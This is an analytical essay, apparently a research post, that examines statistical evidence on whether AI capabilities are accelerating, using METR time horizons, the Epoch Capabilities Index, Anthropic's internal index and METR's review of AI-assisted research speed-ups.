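But the flat stretch probably explains little of the speed-up in METR's published figures. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After a simple rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption seems to have smoothed over the flat stretch, so its chart is closer to a chart of ability than of true time horizons. On the corrected horizons, growth through the flat stretch looks even faster. Nguyen and Fithian do not discuss the change of pace since 2024 or dispute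 that growth has been exponential.

They also warn that the scale could become unusually flat or steep beyond 30 hours, where the old data end. If it became flat, time horizons could rise sharply while ability rose at its usual rate. A hyperbolic rise in them would then not be evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

### The theory behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, came with a forecasting model that gave considerable weight to faster-than-exponential growth in horizons. With that kind of growth, each doubling in the model takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, infinitely many take a total of D/(1 − 0.9), or 10D, months. The resulting curve is a hyperbola with q of about 6.6.

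One of the authors' two main theoretical arguments was that each further increase in task length may require fewer new skills. A model that can plan a month's work and correct its own mistakes may already have most of the skills it needs for two months, whereas going from one hour to two may require new ones. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, this predicts that difficulty will level off for long tasks, which METR could test if it had enough long tasks.

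The other argument was that an AI able to match people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. That is correct, but we can't infer from it when growth should become faster than exponential. The horizon could double at a steady rate for years before then.

The blogger titotal criticised the model in 2025, partly because the curve reaches infinity at nearly the same time whatever the present horizon is. If the first doubling takes four months, a horizon of one hour grows to a month of work in about 22 months. Starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter, under four seconds, would add only about a year. With exponential growth, where every doubling takes four months, it would add 40 months. Titotal also found that the curve fitted past measurements poorly when extended backwards, and thought the theoretical arguments were too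 weak to support it.

The authors replied that they expected the faster growth to come in the future, so it did not have to match the whole record, and that they had also given weight to a plain exponential in the model. They accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. Their defence is coherent, but it means past horizons can't support the forecast's most important assumption.

Early results fell short of the curve in *AI 2027*. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the scenario's faster-than-exponential line reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter doubted that any model would close this almost tenfold gap in under five months. The best 50% horizon grew by at most a factor of about two in that time.

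Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap a year later. The scenario's 80% horizons were more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal research work. This is good evidence against using the curve to predict how much real work AI can do, but a weaker test of the curve itself, because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and AI models do worse on messier work.

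The scenario looks better when judged by the speed of AI research. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, several of whom wrote the scenario, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress about as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. They relied mainly on a METR estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic.

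## The 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's test ran short of long tasks because models improved so quickly. Most AI benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because once scores approach 100%, they can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining dozens of benchmarks of differing difficulty. Epoch AI found a break in the index's trend in 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast.

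### How the index puts models on one scale

The index estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and each extra point of capability multiplies its odds of success by e^α, where α is the benchmark's slope. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model that improves from 140 to 150 therefore goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

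Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models have scores on the benchmarks used for each.

The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the scores to follow a straight line over time or to bend. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

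The numbers are otherwise arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and that old scores can shift when new results arrive. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Linear growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, and hyperbolic growth in time horizons would make the ECI curve upwards. It is less clear whether a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

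A single score also doesn't show differences in what models are good at. Epoch AI found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

### A corner in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, which gave it 149 models. Epoch kept only the 17 models that had set a new record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, leaving out the first and last tenth of the range, and chose the one with the smallest squared error.

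| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |
| Slope before, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

At five points per doubling, these slopes correspond to time horizons that doubled every seven months before the break and every four months after it. The estimated date of the break is imprecise, since the interval covers 17 months. The same method applied to METR's time horizons put the break in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%.

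The broken line had an AIC of 43.6 and a BIC of 47.0, against 48.8 and 50.4 for a single straight line. Epoch AI converts the AIC gap of 5.2 into an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), meaning that the data support the broken line 13.5 times as strongly as the straight line. In 2,000 resampled sets of records, the broken line had the better AIC 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time.

These scores leave out the correction for small samples, which matters with only 17 points. The corrected figures below are recalculated from the published scores and are not Epoch AI's own. With Epoch AI's count of two constants for the straight line and four for the broken one, the correction adds 0.86 to the first score and 3.33 to the second. The gap falls to about 2.7 and the evidence ratio to about 4. Counting the size of the noise as one more constant for each curve, as in the ten-point example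 earlier, reduces the gap to 1.6 and the ratio to 2.2.

Searching for the break date also raises the threshold for statistical significance. The AIC gap implies that the break cut the squared error by 42%, which gives an F value of about 10, just above Andrews's threshold of 8.68. Epoch AI searched a wider range of dates in a much smaller sample than that threshold assumes, so the right threshold for its test should be higher, and the break is close to the borderline of significance.

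### Three early records

In December, Epoch AI left comparing the break with a smooth curve for later work, but its published scores are enough to make the comparison. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 records comes within one point of the single-break model on AICc. The general hyperbola from the first section, in its logarithmic form, comes within half a point, so it is practically tied with the single break on these data. Its singularity falls in the spring of 2028.

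The tie depends on the oldest records, the language models Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, which came out within eight weeks of each other in the winter of 2021–22. The first model in any frontier series is a record by default. The intervals around these three scores are 27 to 33 points wide, and Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023. The table shows the results when the series starts later and the scores are unchanged.

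| Records included | Slope before | Slope after | AICc lead over straight line | AICc lead over quadratic | AICc lead over hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 14, starting with GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | about 4 | about 16 | 19 | 7 | 11 |
| 13, starting with GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 1 | about 16 | 13 | 7 | 11 |

Without the three early models, the break is much clearer and both smooth curves do worse. Progress at the frontier was slow between GPT-4 and the spring of 2024, then fast and fairly steady, and a smooth curve can't bend that sharply. The scores are still based on the assumption that errors are independent, so the larger leads probably overstate the evidence.

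The slope after the break is nearly the same in every row, but the slope before it falls from 8 points a year to 1. The claim that progress "nearly doubled" is therefore much less well supported than the claim that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since the break. In the last row, the earlier slope depends almost entirely on GPT-4, so a ratio based on it would mean very little.

The break still appears when single records are removed from the full series, but the strength of the evidence varies. Removing Gopher raises the corrected lead over the straight line from 2.7 to about 7, while removing GPT-4 Turbo cuts it to about zero. In both cases the later line is still around twice as steep as the earlier one.

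One record in the December data, Gemini 1.5 Pro, seems to have the wrong date. It is listed with a score of 132 and a date in May 2024, but Epoch AI's later data list two versions, one from May with a score of 127 and one from September with a score of 133. Correcting the date removes Gemini 1.5 Pro from the records and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best date for the break then moves to early May 2024 and the corrected lead rises to about 4, so the mistake did not create the break.

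### How soon a doubling would show

In the *Rosetta Stone* paper's test on artificial data, a search like this one usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months. A typical run had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. Capability rose in a straight line until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The program used only these scores to estimate capabilities and then searched the estimates for a break.

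Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

The search has a 38% false alarm rate, so even if it never missed a real doubling, a detection should raise the odds of an acceleration by a factor of only about 2.6. Detection would probably also take longer in practice, because the artificial data had 60 models a year, while the December analysis had about 37, many with very uncertain scores.

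Applied to the real scores, the search found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95. On the ECI scale, the slopes are about 8 points a year before the break and 16 after, almost the same as in December. But the program counted a break as an acceleration only if the ratio was at least 2, so it would not have reported this one.

### Eight curves and unseen data

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI compared curves by how well they forecast later data instead of how well they fit existing data. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. For the ECI, the first forecasts used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their forecast errors over the next six months.

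The eight curves were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with at most one break, a slightly bent line, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon are already roughly logarithmic scales, so even the exponential implies very fast growth, with the time horizon itself growing as an exponential of an exponential.

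Epoch AI also prepared each dataset in four ways, because a cluster of releases can look like faster progress. One version used only records, and another used the main numbered models of three companies. The other two filled in a value for every day, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a line between records. The main conclusions held for all four versions.

Every measure except WeirdML showed a speed-up, and fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best overall forecasts for those three. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. WeirdML may have shown no speed-up because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training models for such conditions.

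Epoch AI tested the ranking by rerunning the comparison without each observation in turn, or without each tenth of the data in the daily versions. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns was added to the set of best curves. Several upward-bending curves met this threshold on individual measures.

The test weakens the case for a hyperbola, but less than it might seem. Epoch AI's version was

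y = a + b/(T − t)

where y is the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon. If the time horizon itself follows a hyperbola, its logarithm follows a − (1/δ) ln(T − t), which is much less curved. When the time left before the singularity halves, the slope of Epoch AI's curve quadruples, while the slope of the ordinary hyperbola on a logarithmic scale only doubles. The ordinary hyperbola was not among the eight curves. The quadratic and the power law are closer to it, and Epoch AI could not rule out upward-bending curves in general.

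The winning pair of lines is a kind of single break, with both a jump and a change of slope. It has a technical cause that analysts can check, but that cause is still not entirely clear because several changes happened within a few months. Epoch AI notes that companies began using more computing power to answer each question, expanded reinforcement learning and trained models to reason in text. Epoch AI also chose the reasoning category after the fact, so the choice is open to the same objection as Perron's break dates.

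A measure taken before reinforcement learning, such as pretraining loss, could help separate these causes. Pretraining loss records how well a newly trained language model predicts text. If reinforcement learning caused the 2024 break in the ECI, pretraining loss should show no break at that date. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves in late 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses the advantages and drawbacks of using such curves to decide when to slow development.

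Epoch AI also warns that the speed-up may not extend beyond programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Training for particular tests is probably a smaller problem. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, capabilities estimated from benchmarks that companies advertise were only about three ECI points higher than those estimated from other benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant. By comparison, the frontier in late 2025 was over 11 points above the level projected from the old trend.

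### Why the break moved to September

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the trend with scores up to that month. The frontier for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on 12 September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. After GPT-4.5, Epoch AI treated every new model as a reasoning model.

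The September analysis puts the break five months later than the December analysis did, and a few weeks after the end of the December analysis's 90% interval. Most of the difference comes from the method. The December analysis required the two lines to meet at the break, while the September analysis allowed a jump between them. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line was at 132.6. Without that jump of nearly five points, the steeper line has to start earlier to reach the same scores. The two September lines cross in early February 2024 if they are extended backwards.

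An estimated break in April 2024 is weak evidence that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived, because a sudden jump that September would move the estimate back to the spring even if progress had not changed by then.

The estimated slope after the break varied much less between analyses than the estimated date of the break. The September estimate of 14 points a year lies within the December interval of 13 to 18. A straight line also fits the 13 reasoning records up to June 2026 well. A quadratic fits only slightly better and scores about two points worse on AICc. The records since October 2025 rose faster, by about 18 points a year compared with 13 before, but seven records in each stretch are too few to establish that the pace changed again.

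### The scores of November 2026

Claude Fable 5 held the record from June 2026 with a score of 162.5, and no model in Epoch AI's data beat it before September. The trend line had reached 165 by then, so progress might have looked slower until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Epoch AI reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174.

The September trend line gives about 168 for that date, and a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the line. A week later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, which makes a fluke in one model's results less likely.

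These scores also test the curves fitted to the 17 records from December 2025. The table extends each of them without refitting.

| Model | Straight line | One break | Hyperbola | Actual ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 155 | 161 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 157 | 163 | 166 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 161 | 169 | 178 | 174 |

The straight line's predictions were far too low every time, which is good evidence that the speed-up was real. The trend break predicted the April and June scores better than the hyperbola did. The November score was about halfway between their two predictions.

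Whether the reasoning trend has started to bend depends heavily on the newest scores. A straight line fits the 13 reasoning records better than a quadratic by two AICc points. Adding only Claude Fable 5.2 puts the quadratic ahead by about seven AICc points and raises the straight line's slope from 14.2 to 15.6 index points a year. The ten-point example had the same problem, with one high final value creating a break. GPT-6 Astra slightly supports a bend, because it reached 169 before November and the trend line does not reach that score until December.

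The scale may have shifted as well. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry 2026) describes a new method for estimating the index that is meant to give better estimates of uncertainty. The September trend used an older method that estimated uncertainty by resampling the scores. The two anchor models stay at 130 and 150 under the new method, but scores far above 150 depend on how that method treats models that get nearly everything right.

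The new formula can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it 22 points above. The full estimate uses many benchmarks and allows for noise, so the effect on the index should be much smaller, but the best models have the most scores near 100%. Tim H (2026) raised this problem six days after Epoch AI announced the record, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A fair test for a new bend would therefore re-estimate the older models by the new method and repeat the fit with several cut-offs.

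## Anthropic's acceleration estimates and METR's review of them

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models. AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scores 179.4 on the AECI and 174 on the public ECI.

In April 2026, Anthropic used the AECI to check whether Claude Mythos Preview, which is larger than its Opus models, had broken the trend. At first, the evidence for a break was one high score. By November there were several more models, and METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

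### Two slope ratios and one new model

Anthropic calculated the slope ratio with the break at two different models:

| Break placed at | Slope before, points a year | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, the only model to set a record after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in early February and Mythos Preview about 161 in early April. The dates matter as much as the scores. A gain of 8 points in two months is 48 points a year, or three times the old pace, but the same gain over four months would be 24 points a year, about one and a half times the old pace. Anthropic's slope of 67.4 points a year corresponds to a gain of 8 points in about six weeks.

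Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 lengthens the second segment, but the speed-up still comes from Mythos Preview. The first segment's slope is almost the same whether the segment ends at Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, which suggests that Opus 4.6 was close to the old line. One extreme observation created the break, as Jeanne Calment's death did for the supposed decline in lifespan.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7. It was about 1 point above the old trend line, within the usual scatter, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratios because it did not set a record. If it had come out first, it would have set a record of about 156 or 157, close to the old line. A frontier series can therefore exaggerate a jump, because it leaves out ordinary models that follow an unusually good one.

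Anthropic wrote that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models" and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Staff who answered an informal survey thought the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this gain would speed up overall progress less than twofold, and that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times as large.

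The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the effect of AI was "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

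### What METR could see

METR published its main findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models.

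Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. Anthropic could refuse requests for data and remove non-public information from the published text. METR disclosed that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

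The redactions affect the explanation of the speed-up more than the AECI trend, which outsiders can see on a published chart. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the dispute. One redaction covers a table of predicted scores for Anthropic's next models, according to *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Outsiders could have tested the trend by comparing those predictions with later results.

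### A break in October 2025

METR put the break at 7 October 2025, earlier than both of Anthropic's dates. The AECI rose by about 15 points a year before the break and 29 points a year after it, so its rate of growth nearly doubled.

| METR's estimate | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
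| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR also judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). This spread is a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval, which holds the method of analysis fixed. The bottom of the wider range, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration.

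The case for a speed-up no longer depends on Mythos Preview alone. Mythos 5 followed in June, and the later Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored 172.5 and 174.5. METR also had data on unreleased models from July onwards, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 4, which finished training in September or October, scored 178.6. If Mythos Preview had been a single jump and progress had then returned to 15 points a year, the best score in October would have been about 168. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have re-estimated the index since April, but a ten-point gap is hard to explain that way.

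With public models only, it was still possible to argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic had suggested in August that new tools and evaluation methods might have caused a one-time jump, so METR tested that explanation. Using only models up to Mythos 5, METR fitted one line with a lasting speed-up and another with a jump and no later speed-up. It then used both to predict the scores of Model 2, Model 3, Opus 5.5 and Model 4. The line with the lasting speed-up missed by 1.9 points and the line with the jump by 3.9. The speed-up predicted better in 81% of METR's statistical resamples, 新智元 reports, which is good but not conclusive evidence against a jump alone.

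A single model now has much less influence on the slope. With two models two months apart, one extra point on the later score adds 6 points a year to the slope. With ten models spread evenly over a year, roughly what Anthropic produced after the break, one extra point on the last score adds about half a point a year. If the last score were as far off the line as Mythos Preview's was in April, the slope would change by only about 3 points a year.

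But the models are not independent. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, infers that each pair came from the same pretrained model. One successful pretraining run could therefore raise several scores at once, so leaving out every Mythos model is a stronger test than leaving out just one. When dprkay did this, the remaining models' scores were rising by 34.8 points a year. That slope may partly reflect smaller models learning from the outputs of Mythos models, but it shows that the speed-up isn't confined to the Mythos series.

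The index itself is now a bigger concern than any one model. Model 4 scored above 50% on all 15 benchmarks it took, so the AECI is running short of hard tests, as METR's time horizons did. Removing three benchmarks with faulty or unusually hard questions raised Model 4's score by 1.1 points, to 179.7, which equals about two weeks of progress at the new pace.

### One break for each company

The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores could be misleading.

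A third explanation is that different companies sped up at different times. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist splits the public ECI by company. The industry-wide break in 2024 was mainly a speed-up at OpenAI, which then held most of the records. Anthropic's models show no break that year. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and this is visible in the public index without any internal models or benchmarks.

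Each company's rate of progress therefore roughly doubled once, and its trend was fairly straight before and after. The frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if its pace had doubled twice. Anthropic was already improving somewhat faster than OpenAI before their respective breaks, so it took the lead after its own. The argument is that both breaks had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted about a year after OpenAI.

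This explanation is simple and fits the lower ratio for all developers. It also weakens a common argument for feedback. Few people thought AI coding agents caused OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough then, and a similar change at Anthropic can also be explained without AI-assisted research.

The main difficulty is timing, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The argument therefore holds only if reinforcement learning did not reach a sufficient scale until later that year. Anthropic's records could show whether that happened, but they aren't public. METR's forecasting test can't distinguish late reasoning training from AI feedback, because both could produce a lasting speed-up.

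### A jump and a smaller change of slope

METR's test also does not rule out a mixture of the two curves it compared. In dprkay's refitting, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. If the faster slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, to give researchers time to learn to use it, the new slope is 1.69 times the old one.

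A larger model could plausibly cause such a jump. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.7, though Anthropic announced them only nine days apart. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and 新智元 reports that this growth was slower after October 2025. But a company can keep total training compute on trend and still produce an uneven series of models. Opus 4.7 might have used less compute than the trend implied, while Mythos Preview used about the expected amount.

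The extra jump makes this account harder to test because it adds another constant to the single-break model, and dprkay chose the jump's position after seeing the scores. The refits are also informal work on a published chart, done with Claude's help, and include no AIC scores or leave-one-out tests. They show that a ratio of around 1.6 is possible, but not that it is more likely than 1.9.

According to the same comment, the pace may have increased more than once, to about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about twice the old rate more recently. A series of straight trend lines, each steeper than the last, would start to resemble the feedback described in the next explanation. The scores are too noisy to show whether there were several breaks or only one.

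### AI that speeds up its own development

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 14 points a year, Anthropic would be gaining about 18 points a year without AI's help, compared with 15 before. The remaining 20% of the acceleration would come from more researchers and more computing power for running models.

The estimate applies to October 2026, not to the date of the break. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In METR's account, one cause therefore replaced another while the slope stayed high. That could have happened, but the AECI chart can't show it. METR said it lacked decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher preferred to explain the break by a factor other than AI, but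 Anthropic redacted what that factor was.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the redacted evidence, argues that AI must speed up researchers' work a great deal to double the pace of overall progress. Progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to reach that pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so Cotra estimates that they would have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

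Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure. In informal polls, they put the speed-up from AI at 1.3 to 1.4 times in spring 2025, about 5 times in June 2026 and about 12 times in October. METR gave these quick answers little weight. Anthropic's calculation in April implied that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain of about fortyfold, so a twelvefold gain would not be enough. The dispute is therefore partly about how much extra research labour helps when compute is limited.

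The interviews are evidence of a large effect on some parts of the work. One researcher said that the time from having an idea to finishing an experiment had fallen by 80%, leaving ideas and computing power as the main constraints. But AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently. AI could make writing code much faster while speeding up overall progress much less.

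### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's internal data count against METR's conclusion. If AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, companies with similar models should see some of the same effect. OpenAI's researchers increased their AI use about tenfold after July, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process). Code output also rose sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher was nearly flat.

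This is a fair challenge, because experiments are closer to research progress than lines of code. It isn't decisive, since a shortage of computing power could limit the number of experiments even as AI helped researchers choose better ones. OpenAI's researchers may also use AI differently from Anthropic's.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

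A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true. AI could be doing a large share of the work but only making up for harder research problems, so the total pace hardly changes. Faster releases could also split the same yearly progress into smaller steps. The October report is more useful evidence on acceleration because it gives a measured trend.

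Even a real doubling on the AECI might not extend to work that is less well specified than its benchmarks. Naam compares horizons inferred from public ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap matters for feedback because improving AI requires a good deal of work with unclear goals.

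### The next year of scores

The competing explanations imply different scores for October 2027. Each projection in the table starts from Model 4's score of 178.6 in October 2026. The projection for the feedback case assumes that the pace doubles again within a year, which is an illustration and not METR's forecast.

| Explanation | Pace, points a year | Best AECI score in October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
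| One-time jump, then the old pace | 15 | 194 |
| Jump and a smaller change of slope | about 24 | 203 |
| One lasting break from reasoning training | 29 | 208 |
| Feedback that keeps strengthening | 29, rising to 58 | about 220 |

Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to 22 to 42 points a year, so a straight line could reach anything from 201 to 221 by October 2027, which covers the last three rows. A score of 220 would not prove that feedback was strengthening, but one near 194 would be strong evidence that the fast period had ended.

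The bend in the curve is more informative than the final score, but it takes time to measure. If Anthropic finishes one new model a month and scores scatter by about 1.9 points (the size of METR's forecast error), it would take about 14 models to detect the bend in the feedback case. A straight line would not rule out feedback, because Cotra's argument implies that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace as improvements get harder to find.

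Comparing companies could identify the cause of Anthropic's break sooner. If Anthropic's trend broke because it adopted reasoning training late, OpenAI has already had its speed-up and its trend line should stay straight. If AI-assisted research is the cause, the lines for OpenAI and Google DeepMind should both steepen as their researchers use more capable agents. If larger models are the cause, each company's line should jump when it introduces a new size of model, with a smaller change in pace afterwards.

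The first new AECI score is 186.3, reached by an internal model, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, citing Kaplan's December article. The best score would have risen from 178.6 to about 181 by early December at the old pace, and to about 184 at the faster pace of 29 points a year. The result counts against a return to the old pace, but it is also above the other predictions, which differ by only about a point at this stage. A commenter in the same thread considered it on trend, because the pace between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would have led to about 185 in mid-November.

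## Where population series and AI series differ

AECI forecasts are in points, and nobody knows how much more able a model becomes when it gains one point. Population has a natural unit, the person, so zero means nobody and two billion is twice as many as one billion. The early population figures may be badly wrong, but it is clear what they are supposed to count.

### One line, four shapes

Suppose the best ECI score starts at 150 and rises by exactly 15 points a year. The table converts this straight line into three other measures:

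- The time horizon doubles with every five points, roughly as it did when Epoch AI launched the index.
- The benchmark score comes from Epoch AI's own formula, for a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1.
- For the last column, imagine that the share of research work AI can do rises steadily from nothing at 150 points to everything at 210. The column gives output per hour of human work if people do only the rest.

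| Year | ECI score | Time horizon, year 0 = 1 | Benchmark score | Output per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 165 | 8 | 82% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 180 | 64 | 95% | 2 |
| 3 | 195 | 512 | 98.9% | 4 |
| 4 | 210 | 4,096 | 99.8% | infinite |

The four measures produce a straight line, an exponential, a curve that levels off and a hyperbola for the same models on the same dates. The hyperbola, in the last column, follows 4/(4 − t), which has a singularity in year 4. Output per human hour becomes infinite that year only because the human hours run out, and nothing explosive happens to the models. All four measures rank the models in the same order, so the shape of a capability curve can't prove anything by itself.

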